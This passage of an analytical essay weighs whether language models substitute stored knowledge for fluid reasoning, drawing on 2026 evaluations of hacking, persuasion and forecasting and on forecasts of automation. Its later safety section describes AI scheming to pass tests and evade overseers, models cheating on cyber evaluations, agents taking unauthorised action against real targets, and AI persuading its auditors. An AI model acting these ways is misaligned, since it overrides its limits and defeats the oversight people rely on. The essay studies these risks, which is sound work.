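There is some evidence that agents are improving at those parts too. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Better decisions would mean fewer failed experiments, though choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than finding a new direction.

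Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could become broad progress. While trying to improve a benchmark score, an advanced system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps updating its weights after release. This would be close to the discovery Tyre expects, and it would let systems gain stronger reasoning without already having it. Agents' public contributions so far, such as faster training for a small model and corrections for known safety failures, include nothing like it.

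## What would substitution mean for strategic power, forecasts and safety?

Tyre thinks there is an 80% chance that AI could be strategically superhuman without strong fluid intelligence, because a broad set of specialised skills would be enough. In 2026 researchers measured three skills that such an AI would probably need: breaking into computer networks, persuading people and forecasting events.

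### Breaking into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on two kinds of cyber task. In the simpler kind, the model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

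The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks in a long series of steps. AISI estimates that its 32-step corporate range would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts but couldn't finish a second range, which includes industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that about a month later, a newer version of the same model finished the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the corporate range, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

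These ranges are moderately novel. Experts build them for the test, so the model probably hasn't seen the particular arrangement of computers and weaknesses, although many of the individual weaknesses are likely to be of familiar kinds. To finish, the model has to link dozens of practised skills. The results are good evidence for Tyre's argument, which depends on AI being able to do this.

But the simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model starts with access to it and is not penalised for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also kept making progress as it used more tokens, up to AISI's limit of 100 million. A model can make up for poor judgement by trying again on an undefended network, but this is riskier on a defended one because each failed attempt may alert someone.

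AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses, but in July it was still using ranges without them. As of 25 November, no post on AISI's *Blog* had a title about results from a defended range.

### Persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders. Members of the public rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. AI changed their ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. It changed them by 4.6 points more than elite competitive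 debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the proposals and had been paid to research them for about eight hours.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. The AI in this follow-up study still beat them by 4.1 points.

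Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Stored knowledge and practised technique were thus enough to match some of the best human debaters. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so its advantage extended beyond changing opinions.

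This task contained little novelty. Each listener was different, but the researchers had fixed the proposals in advance, and ordinary policy questions have plenty of published arguments on both sides. Nobody argued the opposing case in the same conversation, whereas in an election a rival might release an embarrassing document or tell supporters not to talk to chatbots. The experiments also covered only text, so they don't show how well AI would negotiate face to face.

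### Forecasting events

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records of predicting events. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. In October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 the gap had mostly closed. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the results more consistent with equal accuracy than with AI being better.

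Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters and so has a stake in the answer, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that FRI compares improving AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. FRI planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, used current human opponents in its spring tournament, where 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Professional forecasters still beat the bots. But Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* also notes that hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots, so good AI forecasting doesn't require a large organisation. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* expected AI to catch up with the very best human forecasters in about six months.

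The amount of novelty depends on the question. Some ForecastBench questions concern a regularly updated data series, such as whether a price will be higher next month, and the history of the series helps a great deal in answering them. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and superforecasters kept a lead on these for longer. In April they scored 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the best AI (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

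Market questions can involve more unusual events, but ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price, which already reflects other people's reasoning. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. A system could therefore do very well on market questions by copying the price, so a high score is weak evidence that it can reason about unusual events by itself.

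Forecasting tournaments also leave out the kind of prediction that matters most in strategy. An election in Nepal is a new event of a familiar type, and the forecast doesn't affect it. Someone competing for power has to predict how rivals will respond to a move that nobody has tried before.

### What if rivals adapt?

None of these tests included an opponent free to create situations the AI hadn't prepared for, which opponents in a real conflict would have good reason to do. A company under cyberattack can disconnect its computers, plant false files or take orders on paper for a week. Each move makes some of the attacker's knowledge less useful. Defenders who find something the AI handles badly can keep doing it, so they don't need to reason better than the AI about everything. Programs that searched ahead beat Ruoss and colleagues' chess network in a similar way, by exploiting its occasional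 tactical mistakes.

Speed could compensate for some of this. The debaters studied the AI that had beaten them and still lost, because they couldn't type fast enough to use what they had learned. But they had to follow the researchers' rules, and a rival who can set the rules could remove the AI's advantage, for instance by moving the argument to a debate with equal speaking time, which is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues did when they slowed the AI down.

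Running many copies of an AI could help too. If 1,000 independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. But copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may stop them all. Large numbers of copies are therefore more useful against many poorly prepared targets than against one well-prepared target.

The value of retraining depends on how quickly the situation changes. If a rival introduces a new tactic every 30 days and the AI needs three days of practice to handle it, the AI is unprepared 10% of the time. If the tactic changes every four days, it's unprepared 75% of the time. Governments and large companies usually take months to change how they work, which favours the AI, but a military crisis can change within hours. Mythos Preview's improvement between April and May shows that a developer can strengthen a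 model quickly, but the ranges hadn't changed, so it doesn't show that the model could adapt to an opponent.

Rivals will also have their own AI. According to AISI, two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. So an advantage from widely trainable skills might last less than a year, unless its owner used it quickly or kept improving. Tyre's claim is most convincing for a conflict between a leading AI and people who are slow, unprepared or working without AI. We can infer much less from the 2026 tests about a conflict with skilled people whose AI is only slightly behind.

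### Three possible worlds

The same uncertainty about substitution affects forecasts of ordinary automation. Knowledge might replace reasoning almost completely or only up to a limit, or AI might improve only in fields where developers gather training data.

If substitution is nearly complete, automation should spread quickly from programming to the rest of research and office work. Experiments, computing power, laws and slow-moving organisations would limit its pace more than gaps in AI's abilities would. Models would still be better at some tasks than others, but most weaknesses would disappear within a few releases. Research taste would improve soon after technical skill, and agents would need less and less help with long projects.

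A cap would be hard to notice at first. AI would begin with the tasks that need the least fluid reasoning, so early automation could be as fast as it would be without a cap. Automation would then level off as projects waited for people to supply new ideas or interpret strange results. AI would do some parts of a job much better than others, so an agent might write a flawless program for an experiment that couldn't answer the question. More training in a subject would keep raising scores on its standard problems after scores on unfamiliar ones had stopped improving.

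*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* describes a world in which progress depends on data. Mathematics and programming would advance quickly because computers can generate problems and check the answers. Robots might learn a lot in simulators, since the physics of everyday objects is well understood, but the variation among homes and factories is harder to simulate. Medicine would advance more slowly because living bodies are complicated and experiments on them are expensive.

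Automation would then advance field by field. Suppose the economy has 100 fields and developers can prepare training material for eight of them a year. Covering them all would take over 12 years, however good the models became at the first eight. If AI agents doubled the rate by preparing some of the material, it would take about six years. A model's strengths would also depend on where companies invested, so it might be excellent at one country's tax law and poor at its neighbour's.

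| Observation | Nearly complete substitution | Capped substitution | Growth only where there are data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers gather far more data in a neglected field | Large gains, which also help in other fields | Gains mostly on familiar problems | Large gains in that field and few elsewhere |
| A new kind of problem appears | Performance falls little | Performance falls, and practice only partly restores it | Performance falls, then recovers after training |
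| Technical skill improves | Research taste soon follows | Research taste stays behind | Research taste improves only where developers can train it |
| Agents take over routine work | Most other work follows | Progress levels off at the steps that need new ideas | Progress moves from field to field |

The first row suggests a practical experiment. A developer could choose a neglected field, gather a lot of data, and test the model on familiar problems, unfamiliar problems and a neighbouring field. Results on unfamiliar problems would show whether there is a cap, and results in the neighbouring field would show whether each field needs its own data. Different parts of the economy could also be in different worlds.

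Greenblatt's own experiments with agents offer some early evidence. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimates that by March 2026 models had a 50% chance of completing some software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. These tasks were easy to check and needed no new ideas. Models did well on them because they could write tests, run them and keep fixing whatever failed. They did much worse on tasks that a developer can score in training but the model can't easily check while it works.

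Success on checkable software is compatible with all three worlds. Greenblatt's observations about taste help more to distinguish them. He finds that taste improves much more slowly than agents' general abilities and doesn't transfer well between fields. He suggests that it comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the field itself, which fits a world where progress depends on data. If taste stayed poor even after developers trained it directly on good examples, that would be better evidence of a cap.

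### Who expects which world?

Greenblatt's forecast is closest to nearly complete substitution, at least within AI research. He expects AI to automate that research fully before it matches the best people at fluid intelligence, though he thinks its fluid intelligence will first have to become much stronger. In April 2026 he gave a 26% probability to full automation by the end of 2028. By full automation he means that an AI company could fire all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. In the discussion with Benson-Tilsen, he gave medians of about six years for full automation (roughly 2032) and nine years for fluid intelligence at the level of top human experts (roughly 2035).

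At the start of 2025, he put the probability of full automation by the start of 2029 at about 25%. He lowered this to about 15% later that year, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He raised it again in 2026, mainly because agents did better on large software tasks than he had expected. He warns that his probabilities aren't very stable.

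Redwood Research also gives his dates for a weaker milestone called parity. A field reaches parity when it would be better off losing all its human workers than going back to the AI of 2020.

| Milestone | Greenblatt's median | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2031 | Early 2030 |
| Parity in AI's whole supply chain (Greenblatt also includes winning wars) | Late 2034 | Mid-2032 |

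The second milestone is closer to strategic power, and Greenblatt expects it more than three years after the first. It requires AI to run factories and mines as well as plan strategy, so rapid automation of research wouldn't immediately give AI the means to win a war by itself.

Subtracting one median from another can exaggerate the expected delay. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats top experts at essentially all remote work is about 3.5 years later than his median for parity in AI research. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the remaining step to take only about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median further back.

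*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives about a 20% probability to worlds where the need for data seriously slows progress compared with the median timelines of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That comparison will shift as the group revises its dates. In August 2026, the group based one forecast partly on how much AI already speeds up coding. Its member Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a factor of two, but the evidence he considered ranged from 1.04 to 4. Another participant in the debate over Tyre's argument thought that gaps in what developers can train might delay AI that can run the whole economy until 10 to 20 years from now.

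Benson-Tilsen's forecast is the most consistent with a cap on substitution, because he thinks important ideas about general intelligence are still missing. He puts the probability of AGI within ten years at about 5%, and says he would have given less than 2% a decade ago. Greenblatt's median implies about a 50% probability of a similar milestone within nine years, roughly ten times as high. They disagree this much even though both think current models have weak fluid intelligence.

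### Would weak fluid reasoning make AI safer?

Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that an AI's developers didn't intend while appearing to cooperate. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* argues that weak fluid reasoning would make scheming harder. To succeed, an AI might have to pass tests designed to expose it, evade researchers inspecting its network, fool other AI systems that specialise in oversight, and bypass the security of the computers it runs on. Each combination of safeguards could be new to it. If it had to write out its reasoning to solve such a problem, overseers could read its plan.

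That protection is weaker if deception is a practised skill. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network plays well without writing down any reasoning, because it learned to judge moves during training. If training accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, the model could likewise learn to hide them without writing down any reasoning. Overseers who read its chain of thought might then miss this habitual deception, though reading it would still help them catch deception that the model had to plan.

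An AI can also cause harm without a subtle plan. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI detected this behaviour, which somewhat supports the view that oversight still works. But detection didn't stop the agents in the routine test from acting against real targets.

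A system with weak fluid reasoning could also undermine oversight through persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit it. In their experiment, the AI lost its advantage over skilled debaters when it had to write short messages at human speed. An auditor could impose similar limits on a model that argues for its own safety, but this would be only a partial defence because the model would still be about as persuasive as an elite debater.

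People can also supply the reasoning that an AI lacks. A model that couldn't plan a campaign of fraud or political repression might still carry one out for someone who could. Tyre thinks misuse and concentration of power would be among the main dangers if AI were highly skilled but had weak fluid intelligence. Making it harder for AI systems to scheme would do little to reduce either danger.

If substitution is capped, AI's help with safety research would be limited as well. Greenblatt has had agents complete well-specified parts of safety projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The agents' poor judgement was his biggest obstacle, and he partly made up for it by having them do the work much more thoroughly. Under a cap, AI could run far more safety tests, but people would still have to work out which new dangers to test for.

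### What if a better learner arrives later?

Slower progress with language models could make a later advance more abrupt. If models kept failing on unfamiliar problems, companies would have a strong incentive to find a method that learns from fewer examples. By the time someone found one, the industry would already have enormous data centres and large numbers of agents skilled at engineering. Tyre expects very rapid progress if the new method supplies the one missing ability.

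Suppose a company needs 90 days to train its best model, and a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation. The company could train an equally good model in nine days, or train for the full 90 days and get a model that would previously have required ten times as many computers. Neither would require a new data centre, so governments and safety researchers might have little warning.

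Much of today's safety research might not apply to the new system. One reader of the essay points out that technical safety researchers mostly study language models and often assume that their findings will carry over to later systems. Google DeepMind, for instance, bases its safety approach on the assumption that general AI capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps. Methods for interpreting a transformer might not work on a different kind of network, and overseers couldn't read the system's chain of thought if it didn't write one. If the system kept learning after release, it could also become quite different from the version that passed the safety tests. Secure computers and limits on what an AI may do without approval would probably still be useful.

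A new method could also be easier to steal than a current model. According to the essay, more of an AI company's value might then lie in its algorithms than in its finished weights. Someone who understands an algorithm can sometimes explain it in a few pages, whereas stealing weights requires copying very large files.

The jump might still be gradual. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that some algorithms may show their full advantage only in large models, so developers could need many expensive experiments to make a new algorithm work. The extra years before that algorithm is discovered would also give safety researchers more time, though they would have to spend some of it on methods that don't depend on how language models work. If substitution is nearly complete, companies could reach very powerful AI with language models, so current safety research would remain relevant, but researchers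 would have less time to finish it.

Developers could look for early signs of a sudden jump by measuring how many examples small experimental models need to learn an unfamiliar task. A large fall in that number would be a reason to repeat the safety tests before training a bigger version.
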